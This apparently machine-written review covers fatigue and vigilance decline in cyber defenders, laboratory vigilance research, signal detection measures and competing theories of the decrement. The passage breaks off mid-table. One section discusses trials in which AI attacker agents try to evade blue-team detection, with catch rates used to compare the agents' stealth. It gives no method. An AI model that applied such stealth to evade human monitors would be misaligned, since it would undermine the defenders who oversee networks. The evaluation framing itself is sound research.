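# Fatigue and time-on-task decline in cyber defenders during long exercises

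## Monitoring a network for hours: what can decline and how it is measured

Cyber defenders watch an organisation's computers and network traffic for signs of intruders and respond to what they find. Many work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs run around the clock and that a full team most often has two to ten people. Defenders also take part in exercises, in which a defending group, the blue team, guards a practice network against a staged attack for hours or days at a stretch.

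*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes how radar operators in the Second World War became much less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement, and it is a reason to expect network defenders to get worse as the hours pass. It is less clear whether the effect carries over to network defence. That depends on what defenders do during a shift, which of several kinds of tiredness affects them, and how the decline in detection is measured.

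### From sensor to escalation

Sensors such as intrusion detection systems inspect network traffic and system logs and flag whatever matches a rule. A central SIEM (security information and event management) system collects the results and presents them as alerts. A junior or "tier-1" analyst then triages each alert, deciding whether it could be a real attack or can be closed. The junior analyst passes possible attacks to a more experienced analyst, who investigates in depth and may warn the owner of the affected network. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in a commercial SOC, and most accounts of the field are similar.

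Almost all alerts that reach the queue are harmless, because the people who write detection rules prefer a false alert to a missed intruder. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted 115 million network alerts over four years at an American supercomputing centre with a nine-person SOC. The sensors produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Roughly half were "benign triggers", meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. About 0.01% belonged to successful attacks. This share estimates the signal probability, the proportion of displayed events that are real signals, though software disposed of some alerts before anyone saw them. The signal is even rarer when counted by attack, because the centre suffered only eleven successful attacks in the period and one of them set off about 1,100 alerts.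 Four of the eleven left no sign in the network alerts, so even a fully attentive analyst could not have detected them there.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-month study of a university SOC in which two of the researchers worked as analysts. To triage a typical alert, they checked the reputation of an internet address with an outside service, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, identified that machine in another tool, and found its owner in a fourth. They spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time judging the alerts.

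Investigations vary a good deal in length. Kersten, Beelen and their co-workers recorded 400 investigations by five junior analysts, who took a median of four actions per alert and eight when the alert came from a real attack. *SherAgent* (2026) gives 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert, so 24 to 48 of them would fill an eight-hour shift.

AI is taking over some of this work. Banstola's team built an agent that does the lookups and drafts the report, and estimated that its heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. So in most SOCs, evidence about analysts who gather and weigh the facts themselves still applies, at least in part.

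Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009) observed that intrusion detection work mixes monitoring with problem solving. This matters here because the vigilance decrement is a finding about monitoring. *Stress and Workload Profiles of Network Analysis* (Greenlee, Funke and colleagues, 2016) compared laboratory versions of the two kinds of work. In the triage task, 27 people watched a list of connections that updated 8 or 16 times a minute for 40 minutes, and had three seconds to press a key whenever a new entry matched an older one in a particular way. In the escalation task, 44 people judged 45 alerts at their own pace, collecting evidence from several screens. Both groups reported high mental demand, at 76 and 80 on a scale of 100. The triage group rated time pressure about as high, at 70, while the escalation group rated it well below mental demand. The participants were students and other young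 adults, and the researchers had not designed the two experiments for comparison, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Real triage falls between these tasks. An analyst watching a live dashboard for something odd is doing work close to a radar operator's. An analyst investigating a suspicious login is solving a problem, sets the pace and gets constant small results. Decline during an investigation might appear as a skipped check, a thinner report or a case closed too soon, rather than a missed signal. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) treats drops in the completeness and written depth of investigations as signs of decline. This seems the right approach, but the study served to benchmark a vendor's product, so its results need caution.

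### Five things that go by the name of fatigue

People use "fatigue" to describe both an analyst who has watched one screen for two hours and one who has wanted to quit for months. The word covers at least five processes, each with a different timescale.

| Process | What it grows with | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Minutes or hours at the same work without a break | A break or a change of task |
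| Lost sleep | Hours awake, and short nights beforehand | Sleep |
| Time of day | The body clock, with alertness usually lowest before dawn | Waiting for morning; slow adjustment to night work |
| Stress over days | The pressure of an exercise or incident | An easing of that pressure |
| Burnout | Months of strain in the job | Lasting changes to the work, or leaving it |

Fatigue in the strict sense is tiredness, which may come from long work, lost sleep or the time of day. The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance, and it can appear even in a well-rested person at ten in the morning. Greenlee and his co-workers distinguish the acute stress that a task causes while someone is doing it from the chronic occupational stress that cyber operators attribute to factors such as leadership and shift work. A questionnaire about chronic stress is little help in predicting whether an analyst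 will miss an alert in the next hour.

The common industry phrase "alert fatigue" fits none of the five rows because it describes overload, which can be present from the first minute of a shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces it to the mismatch between sensors tuned to miss as little as possible and a limited number of analysts.

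Time on task, lost sleep, the body clock and sustained pressure can all reduce detection during a long exercise. If a blue-team member's detection falls at four in the morning of the second night, three hours after the last break, any of them could be the cause. Separating them takes comparisons that exercises seldom provide unless they are planned, such as between two analysts at the same hour, one fresh from a break and the other not.

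Learning usually improves performance as an exercise goes on, which can hide the effects of fatigue. A blue team often starts on a network its members have never seen, where routine backups can look like data theft. After a day they know which machines are noisy and which alerts recur. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues saw this effect in ordinary SOC work, where analysts drew on memory for information about related alerts in 22% of investigations. One analyst avoided rechecking an address because an earlier case had already established which of two machines had sent the malware. Such memories don't always help, since more than half of the 596 alerts in the sample behind *SherAgent* had no precedent. Still, if a team detects as much on the third day as on the first, learning may have offset fatigue, so steady detection is weak evidence that fatigue had no effect.

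Experience can also lower detection. Gawron notes that newly trained operators decline more over a watch than experienced ones. One explanation is that training packs many signals into a short time, so when new operators discover on real duty how rare signals are, they report them less and less readily. Similarly, learning a network well can improve an analyst's detection, but learning that nothing ever happens on it can reduce it.

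### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, d' and c

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these effects using two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of real signals that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless events that the person reports by mistake. A fall in H alone is ambiguous. The person may have become worse at telling attacks from ordinary traffic, or may have begun to require more evidence before reporting an attack.

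The theory pictures each event as leaving an impression of suspiciousness in the analyst's mind. Harmless events give a bell curve of impressions, attacks give another bell curve further up the scale, and the two overlap. The analyst reports anything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the peaks. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

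d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33. A d' of zero means that the person cannot tell signals from harmless events at all. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to report, and a negative c means that they report too readily.

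Suppose an analyst starts a shift catching 80% of attack signals and wrongly reporting 1% of harmless events. Some hours later, the hit rate has fallen to 69%. The table shows two possible explanations.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 69% | 1% | 2.82 | 0.92 |
| Later, false alarms also down | 69% | 0.38% | 3.17 | 1.09 |

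If the false-alarm rate (F) has stayed at 1%, sensitivity has dropped from 3.17 to 2.82. The criterion also rises a little, because the midpoint between the curves has moved while the threshold has not moved relative to harmless events. If F has fallen to about 0.4%, the analyst can still tell attacks from ordinary traffic as well as before and has only become more cautious about reporting.

Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items late in a shift. This usually happens because their criterion has changed, and the remedies that work for that would fail if their sensitivity had declined. Similarly, reminding an analyst that false reports are welcome might correct a drifting criterion, but it would not restore lost sensitivity.

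Only the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two lower rows, and it differs by about six per thousand harmless events. An analyst who judges 100 harmless alerts in an hour will make one false report on average at the higher rate and 0.4 at the lower. The chance of making none in that hour is 37% at the higher rate and 68% at the lower, so an hour without false reports is weak evidence for either rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe the extreme case, a floor effect, in which people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so the rate can hardly fall and a more cautious criterion can't be distinguished from a loss of sensitivity.

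A count of zero also makes d' impossible to calculate, since z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of signals and harmless events. With this correction and 100 harmless events, one false alarm instead of none lowers d' by 0.41, which is more than the entire decline in the example.

The formula for d' also measures sensitivity accurately only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can test this assumption with graded confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no reports. Neither measure accounts for an analyst who has stopped looking. If attention is elsewhere 14% of the time, hits fall from 80% to 69%, false alarms fall to 0.86%, and d' falls to 2.88, even though the analyst discriminates as well as ever when paying attention. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, an analysis of 356 people on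 a monitoring task, estimates such lapses separately for this reason.

### Why a changing defender matters in a trial

In a trial of an AI attacker against live defenders, an AI agent tries to break into a practice network and reach a set goal, such as a protected file, while a blue team tries to notice and stop it. Each attempt is an attack run. The catch rate is the share of runs that the defenders detect before the attacker reaches its goal. Organisers compare catch rates to judge which of two AI systems is stealthier, or whether a new defensive tool helps.

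The catch rate depends on both the system's stealth and the defenders' performance. If a blue team catches 80% of one system's runs in the morning and 69% of another's late in the evening, the second system may be harder to detect, or the two may be equally stealthy and the defenders may have declined as in the table above. Learning could instead make the later system look easier to detect than it is, because the defenders would have spent all day studying the earlier system's traces. Run timing, meaning when a run starts and ends relative to the defenders' shift, breaks and handovers between shifts, may therefore affect the result.

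Trials also change how often an attack occurs. Real attacks are so rare that Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had to inject ten into their SOC's data. As a result, 22 of the 200 alerts in their study, or 11%, were attack-related, compared with the 0.01% that Yang's team measured. A blue team in a trial also knows to expect an attack. If people set their criterion for reporting partly by how often they expect a signal, as Gawron's account of new operators suggests, the same analysts may report more readily in a trial than on an ordinary night. The catch rate from the trial would then overstate the share of attacks they catch in normal work.

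## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar for the small blips that marked German submarines, and they missed more of them the longer they watched. This happened even though the crews were thoroughly trained and had obvious reasons to concentrate, so the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, describes his experiments as the first systematic attempt to study vigilance in the laboratory. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the practical aim was to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators.

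### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface. It advanced by the same distance every second, but occasionally jumped twice as far. This double jump was the signal, and participants pressed a Morse key when they saw one. According to Ustun, Ozer and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Overload Measured by Computerized Mackworth Clock Test*, each half-hour contained twelve double jumps, all in the first 20 minutes, at gaps of between 45 seconds and five minutes. Mackworth counted a jump as missed if the participant did not respond within eight seconds. Since the pointer moved about 1,800 times in half an hour, the signal probability was roughly 0.7%.

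In results published in 1948, people who watched for signals for two hours without a break detected about 10% fewer after the first half-hour, and their detection declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Another group watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched for another half-hour. Shalev reports that this group recovered fully after the break.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert during the two hours. Some participants had to listen for a telephone while they watched. They did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. Others had a second display on which an aircraft appeared to enter a danger zone after an hour. They had standing instructions to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but the instructions made no difference.

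Mackworth reported only misses, so we can't tell from his results whether people became worse at seeing the double jump or more reluctant to report it. A modern version of the clock doesn't always produce a decline. Ustun and her co-workers gave seven school students ten short runs in a row and found no significant change between the first run and the last. Seven people are too few to establish much, and the program told them after each response whether they were right. Mackworth had found that such feedback could reduce or remove the decline.

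### Steep early loss, then levelling

Other laboratories soon found similar declines with other displays. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three early curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

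Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, examined whether declines in detection over time share a common shape. He gathered 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. Plotted together, the results showed no clear pattern, and sorting the studies by signal rate or event rate helped little. When he sorted them by how well people detected the signal at the start, most of the groups showed a quick fall followed by a levelling off. The average loss was ten percentage points, half of it within 15 minutes, almost all of it by 35 minutes, and the rest within the hour.

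Teichner drew his curves by eye. A formula that roughly matches them is

D(t) = D₀ − L × (1 − 2^(−t/15))

where D(t) is the percentage of signals detected after t minutes, D₀ is the percentage at the start and L is the total loss. For a person who starts at 80% and eventually loses ten points, it gives 75% after 15 minutes, 72% after 35 minutes and just under 71% after an hour.

The ten-point average is uncertain because it is subject to two opposing biases. Few of the studies had properly measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began, so Teichner used the highest score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, which makes the later scores look like a decline even where there was none. Studies that reported one score for every 10, 20 or 30 minutes bias the average the other way, because their first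 score already includes part of the drop. In an exercise that scored defenders by the hour, the first score would include even more of it.

Losses varied widely around the average. In studies where people began by detecting more than 90% of signals, the line through the raw points levelled off near 70%, a loss at least twice the average. Where they began below 40%, there was no visible decline. Teichner left out experiments with a continuously sweeping clock hand because their losses were usually far larger than in other experiments. He attributed the difference to eye fatigue, since following a moving hand requires effort from the eyes as well as attention.

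Detection can also start to fall much sooner than Mackworth's half-hour. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley note that the decline sometimes begins within five minutes. They cite a 1983 experiment by Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang in which people watched for a zero in a stream of blurred digits. In a 2019 comparison of humans with jumping spiders, Melrose and colleagues divided the watch into three periods of about four minutes each. The humans' detection rate fell from about 80% of targets to about 70%, and the spiders' rate also fell.

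### Rare signals, faint signals and fast events

People detect more signals, and respond to them faster, when signals are more common. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36% across groups. *The vigilance decrement* reports that hits and false alarms both rose with signal probability and tended to fall as the session went on. People became more cautious over time, and more so where signals were rarer. Detection still declines over time when signals are fairly common. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images for any that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the others, at probabilities of 10, 15 and 20%, and their detection rate showed a robust decline.

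According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who practise with frequent signals later detect more than people who practise with rare ones, whatever the signal probability in the later test. This seems to conflict with Gawron's account, in which training with frequent signals makes new operators decline more on real duty. Both could be true if such training makes people more willing to report signals, because they would then start with a higher detection rate, which would have more room to decline.

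Signals in all of these experiments were far more frequent than in a SOC. The 0.01% probability that Yang and colleagues measured is about one seventieth of the probability in Mackworth's clock test. At Baddeley and Colquhoun's pace of one event every two seconds, a signal that rare would appear about once every five and a half hours, and each participant would have to watch for weeks before a laboratory could calculate a hit rate. The trend in the disc experiment suggests that participants would be even more cautious at 0.01%, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

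People miss faint and brief signals more often, and their detection of these signals also declines more over a session. Teichner describes an experiment by Baker (1963) in which the signal was a pause in a clock hand's sweep. The loss in detection over the session was modest for pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds and very large for shorter ones. Lengthening a signal continues to improve detection up to about four seconds. Corcoran and colleagues (1977) found that making the sounds louder halfway through a listening task raised detection for the rest of the session.

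Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that people show no decline in detecting a signal that stays in view. This matters for network defence because an alert in a queue remains there until someone closes it, while an analyst who is looking elsewhere will miss a brief spike on a live dashboard.

The event rate, meaning the number of events a person must inspect per minute, strongly affects performance. At faster rates people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their performance tends to decline more steeply. Several experimenters found that faster rates did harm even when they added signals in proportion to keep the signal probability constant. The effect is therefore not explained by signal probability alone, which falls when only harmless events are added. Irregular timing also lowers performance. When events arrive exactly every two seconds, a person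 can rest briefly between them, but unpredictable timing prevents this.

A sudden change in event rate can affect detection as much as the rate itself. Krulewitz and colleagues (1975) found that people switched abruptly from a slow event rate to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who worked at the fast rate throughout. People switched from fast to slow did better than those who worked at the slow rate throughout. A defender who receives a burst of alerts after a quiet hour is in a similar position to the people switched from slow to fast.

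The effect of task complexity is much less clear. Jerison (1963) had people monitor three displays at once and saw detection fall from the first signal onward. In experiments from the same period, Adams and colleagues used displays with 6 to 36 sources and watches of several hours. They found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. Results with numbers and letters are just as inconsistent. Gyles and colleagues describe an experiment with pairs of digits in which detection fell over time when the signal followed a simple rule and rose when the rule was more complicated. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise.

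Their own experiment is closer to an analyst's work than most. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings and judged whether the group came from a higher or a lower range, with signals in 20% of cases. The researchers estimated that participants' attention lapsed more often in the last four minutes than in the first four, and that they guessed "yes" less often during lapses. But participants also became more precise at estimating the average reading. These changes partly cancelled out, and detection hardly changed. Practice can have a larger effect. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), participants responded automatically to consistent signals after several hundred trials, and their performance then stayed stable for the whole session.

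### Parasuraman and Davies's classification

Parasuraman and Davies proposed in 1977 that some of the contradictions between experiments came from treating all monitoring tasks as one kind. They sorted tasks by the sense involved, the number of sources, the event rate and the type of comparison. In a simultaneous task, the display shows everything needed for the judgement, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the person must compare what they see with a standard held in memory, as when both lights sometimes dim together and can only be compared with their earlier brightness.

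When the published experiments were sorted this way, sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, defined as at least 24 events a minute. The sense involved and the number of sources did not seem to matter.

Parasuraman then tested the idea in 1979 with sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, the sounds were bursts of noise, and the signal was a tone inside a burst. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. He doubled the number of signals at the faster rate to keep their probability the same. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, but sensitivity declined only in the group with the successive task and the fast rate. In a follow-up with lights, sensitivity again fell only when people had to remember the standard for comparison.

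In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember tested the classification against a larger body of work in a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, which included 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of random variation. *The vigilance decrement* reports an average effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many outside the one category where Parasuraman and Davies expected it to fall.

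An effect of 0.73 does not translate into a percentage of missed signals. It was calculated relative to the statistical error in the comparison over time. Where the same people supply both scores, that error leaves out steady differences between them, so the effect can look larger than it would against the full spread of human ability. The analysis also covers only sensitivity, so people in a condition with an effect of zero may still have detected fewer signals because they became more cautious.

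See and her co-authors also distinguished sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from symbolic ones, such as a particular digit. This let them estimate how the loss of sensitivity changes as the event rate rises from 5 to 60 a minute.

| Type of comparison | Sensory signal | Symbolic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Loss shrinks slightly | Loss grows from near 0 to about 0.5 |
| Successive (standard held in memory) | Loss grows from near 0 to about 1.0 | Loss shrinks slightly |

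An analyst who decides whether a login is unusual for a particular employee is comparing symbols with a remembered pattern, so the task belongs in the bottom right cell. Faster events did not add to the loss in that cell. This result is weak evidence about analysts' work, because the experiments mostly used isolated digits and letters, which are very different from a login record. Researchers still dispute how often sensitivity falls at all. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attribute the decline in their task to growing caution.

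### From a 40-minute session to an eight-hour shift

Most of these experiments lasted two hours or less, and many lasted under one, so their curves are not a safe basis for predicting performance in the sixth hour of a shift. If detection starts at 80% and falls by ten points in 35 minutes, a straight line through those two points reaches zero after four hours and 40 minutes, which is absurd. The levelling curve errs the other way, predicting that an analyst loses less than a twentieth of a percentage point between the second hour and the eighth.

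Longer studies suggest that performance can decline further after it levels off. In *Sustained vigilance I*, participants kept a continuous watch for 24 hours. They declined more slowly than the experimenters had expected from earlier research, and their detection was worst after 16 to 18 hours. A process that finishes within 35 minutes can't explain a low point that late. The experimenters attributed it to time on watch, but by then the participants had also gone a long time without sleep and the hour of the day had changed, so the result can't be attributed to the vigilance decrement alone. In a shorter and more realistic test, Johnson and McMenemy (1989) put American soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty. The soldiers became slower to detect targets over the watch, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

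Breaks are another reason why the decline measured in short experiments doesn't extend to a whole shift. In an experiment by Jenkins (1958), a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. SOC analysts seldom watch one display for eight hours. They also write reports, take calls and fetch coffee, and any of these may partly restore their performance. A shift is probably more like a series of short watches than one long one. If so, detection in the sixth hour depends heavily on when the analyst last stopped watching.

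The restarts may be incomplete, however. Warm and colleagues (1989) simulated three consecutive 12-hour working days, with one-hour monitoring tasks between spells of data entry. Participants reported growing more drowsy, strained and fatigued over each day and across the three days, especially when the monitoring task relied on memory and the data entry was heavy. Warm and colleagues suggested that people doing the memory task had put in more effort to maintain their performance. If so, detection scores could hold steady for hours while the effort needed to maintain them rose.

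Laboratory participants also have less experience than working analysts. Teichner complained that most experiments gave people a few minutes of practice and then tested them once or twice. He cited two studies in which practice considerably reduced misses. He also suspected, from sitting through such experiments himself, that motivation drops with every session. An analyst with a year in the job has had time for both effects to develop, and a short experiment with novices can't show which is larger.

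### How much people differ

The classic experiments are a poor basis for predicting an individual's performance, because Mackworth published no standard deviations for his clock test, and the variation that See and her co-authors reported is between experimental conditions, not between people.

The problem is worse when there are few signals. Suppose that everyone in a clock test has an 80% chance of detecting each signal in the first half-hour and a 70% chance in the second. With twelve signals in each half-hour, about 37% of people would detect at least as many in the second as in the first, by chance. An observer might conclude that these people don't tire, while others would appear to lose 30 points or more.

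Chance also makes it hard to see whether a person's decline is stable from one session to the next. Suppose people's true declines vary with a standard deviation of ten points, and each person's true decline is identical on two different days. The correlation between their measured declines on the two days would be only about 0.25. A low correlation in such a test is therefore weak evidence that decline is unstable, and finding a handful of people who did well twice is weak evidence that it is stable.

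Some evidence suggests that vigilance is not a single general ability. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people's scores on visual and auditory watches often correlate weakly or not at all, though the correlation rises when both tasks require the same kind of judgement. A person's performance also varies within a session. Jenkins gave his participants a second task, pressing a button whenever a light flashed, and found that they detected the most signals and made the fewest false reports when they were responding quickly to the light.

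Measuring one person's decline with any precision takes far more signals than Mackworth used. To estimate a fall in detection from 80% to 70% with a standard error of five points, an experimenter would need about 150 signals in each period. In a half-hour period, signals would then come five times a minute and no longer be rare.

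## Explanations of the decline and the tests between them

Psychologists agree that people often miss more signals as a long watch goes on, but they dispute why. Some think monitoring uses up a limited mental capacity, others that it is too dull to hold attention, and others that people gradually lose control over where their attention goes. The answer affects whether rest, more interesting work or a stronger reason to concentrate would help a flagging analyst.

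### Depletion, understimulation and failing control

The best-known account, resource depletion, comes from Warm, Parasuraman, Matthews and their co-workers. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, describe mental resources as pools of energy that a task drains and rest refills. Continuous monitoring leaves no time to refill them, so people have less and less capacity to tell signals from harmless events. Some versions have one general pool, while others have separate pools for different kinds of work.

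Understimulation accounts assume the opposite, that monitoring demands too little. In the "mindlessness" version, people start responding automatically and take in less of everything. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) contrasts this with the mind-wandering version, in which people keep thinking, but about things unrelated to the task.

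Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined parts of these ideas in 2015. In their resource-control account, a person has the same total capacity throughout the watch and divides it between the task and unrelated thoughts. Keeping that capacity on the task takes deliberate control, which weakens with time. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) groups this account with theories in which people reduce their effort when the rewards no longer justify it.

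| | Harder task | Stronger motivation | Change of task | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Steeper decline | Better performance throughout, but the same decline | Helps if the new task draws on different resources | Restores capacity |
| Understimulation | Gentler decline, because the task holds attention better | Gentler decline | Helps if the new task is more engaging | Helps by breaking the monotony, so a short interruption may be enough |
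| Failing control | Steeper decline, because a wandering mind costs more | Gentler decline, or none | Helps if it renews attention to the goal | Helps if control recovers |

Robison and his co-authors state the contrast on motivation explicitly. Several other entries are inferences from the proposed mechanisms, and not every theorist would accept them.

The evidence on task difficulty counts against simple understimulation. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes experiments in which accuracy fell more when people had to hold locations, or both locations and words, in memory. Participants in the number-monitoring experiment by Gyles and colleagues also found the task demanding, rating its mental effort at 80 out of 100 after only 12 minutes. But these findings don't separate depletion from failing control, since performance should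 decline more on a harder task under either explanation.

Physiological evidence has the same weakness. Fraulini and his colleagues report that blood flow in the brain speeds up at the start of a watch and then slows, and slows more in tasks that rely on memory. They interpret this as physical resources running down, but it could equally be what happens when someone stops trying. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) found that control over attention declined alongside vigilance, as Thomson's account requires, though depleted resources could also weaken both.

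Varying motivation provides a sharper test. Robison's team had 595 students watch a stream of characters for nine minutes and press a key whenever they saw a zero. Each character flashed for 40 milliseconds over a patterned background, and one in six was a zero. The task had five blocks separated by ten-second pauses. During each pause, about half the students saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished, while the rest saw only a countdown. Sensitivity (d') fell by 0.17 per block without feedback, or about 0.7 from the first block to the last, and by 0.03 per block with feedback, or about 0.1 overall.

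Depletion does not easily explain this, because both groups had the same amount of rest. It could still do so if people start with capacity in reserve and feedback led them to draw on it, but that might hide a decline for nine minutes, not for a whole shift. In some earlier experiments feedback removed the decline, in others it raised performance without changing the decline, and in a few it made no difference. Even false feedback helped in several, which suggests that the benefit comes from motivation and not from learning to do the task better.

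### The dispute over sensitivity

Depletion and failing control both explain why people might become worse at telling signals from harmless events. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that the evidence for this loss of sensitivity was very weak. They pointed to a floor effect, in which growing caution looks like lost sensitivity because people already make almost no false alarms, so that rate can barely fall further. Suppose someone makes no false alarms in either half of a watch, and the hit rate falls from 95% to 85%. With the usual correction for zeros, d', the measure of sensitivity, falls by 0.61, even if the person has only become more cautious. Expectancy theory, which dates from the 1950s, attributes such caution to people learning how rare the signals are.

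Thomson and his colleagues illustrated the argument with a 12-minute online task. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to four-legged animals such as "llama". One group's stream also contained lures, such as "lobster", which drew enough false alarms for the researchers to see a change in their rate. When the researchers counted only false alarms to lures, they found that participants grew more cautious over time but did not lose sensitivity.

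Fraulini and colleagues object that lures add a third category of event. A person may use one threshold to separate lures from ordinary words and another to separate four-legged animals from lures, so a single d' no longer describes the task. They add that a lack of false alarms distorts estimates of both the criterion and sensitivity. But this problem also weakens any study with almost no false alarms in the 1995 meta-analysis, which is their main evidence for lost sensitivity.

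The same five critics then repeated the experiment with 130 students in a laboratory. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) report in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* that whether the original result was replicated depended on the index used. The online study had found a sharp fall in A', an alternative to d' that is meant to avoid assuming bell curves. In the laboratory, both A' and d' rose. When the researchers counted only false alarms to lures, sensitivity did not fall reliably in either study. The laboratory participants made fewer hits and fewer false alarms as time went on, as people do when they grow more cautious about responding.

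A' and d', two measures of sensitivity, can move in opposite directions on the same data. If the hit rate falls from 95% to 85% and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, d' rises from 3.29 to 3.61 while A' falls from 0.97 to 0.96. A claim that sensitivity fell is therefore hard to interpret without the hit and false-alarm rates.

Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend tasks that produce enough false alarms to show whether their rate rises or falls, since lost sensitivity should raise it and a stricter criterion should lower it. They propose a stream of images in which a few stay on screen slightly longer than the rest. In a later experiment of this kind, Skinner and colleagues asked people to judge every image as short or long, so that a missing answer revealed a lapse. The criterion (c) rose by about 0.07 with each five-minute block, while sensitivity (d') did not change reliably. Missing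 answers became more common but did not cause the shift in criterion.

Other researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. If people become more cautious about reporting a signal (a stricter criterion), the curve moves sideways. Lost sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even strong signals. Gyles and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found, among 129 people, decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of growing caution and only slight evidence of lost sensitivity. With 356 people, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity and traced an earlier finding of such a loss to a badly specified model. A preregistered replication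 by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, interpret the curve studies similarly.

Still, sensitivity probably does fall in some tasks. Among Robison's students without feedback, the estimates imply that hits fell by about three percentage points per block while false alarms rose by about 0.4 points. Growing caution would have lowered both. The zeros in that task were brief and hard to see, like the blurred digits that produced a rapid decline in 1983. Analysts can reread an alert, so it has little in common with these stimuli.

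### Small changes in a number-monitoring task

In their number-monitoring experiment, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers reading activity levels from four servers. The levels came from a bell curve with a mean of 490 for normal activity or 510 for malicious activity, and a standard deviation of 20 for both. A perfect observer who averaged all four readings would reach a d' of 2.0, compared with 1.0 for one who used a single reading. The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 180 of them.

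In their model, a participant is either attentive or in a lapse on each trial. An attentive participant estimates the average reading, with some error, and reports malicious activity if the estimate exceeds a cutoff. A participant in a lapse guesses. The probability of a report is

P(yes) = (1 − λ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + λ × g

where R is the true average of the four readings, κ is the cutoff, τ is the typical size of the error, λ is the lapse rate and g is the share of lapses in which the person guesses "yes". The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

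| | First four minutes | Last four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate (λ) | 5% | 7% |
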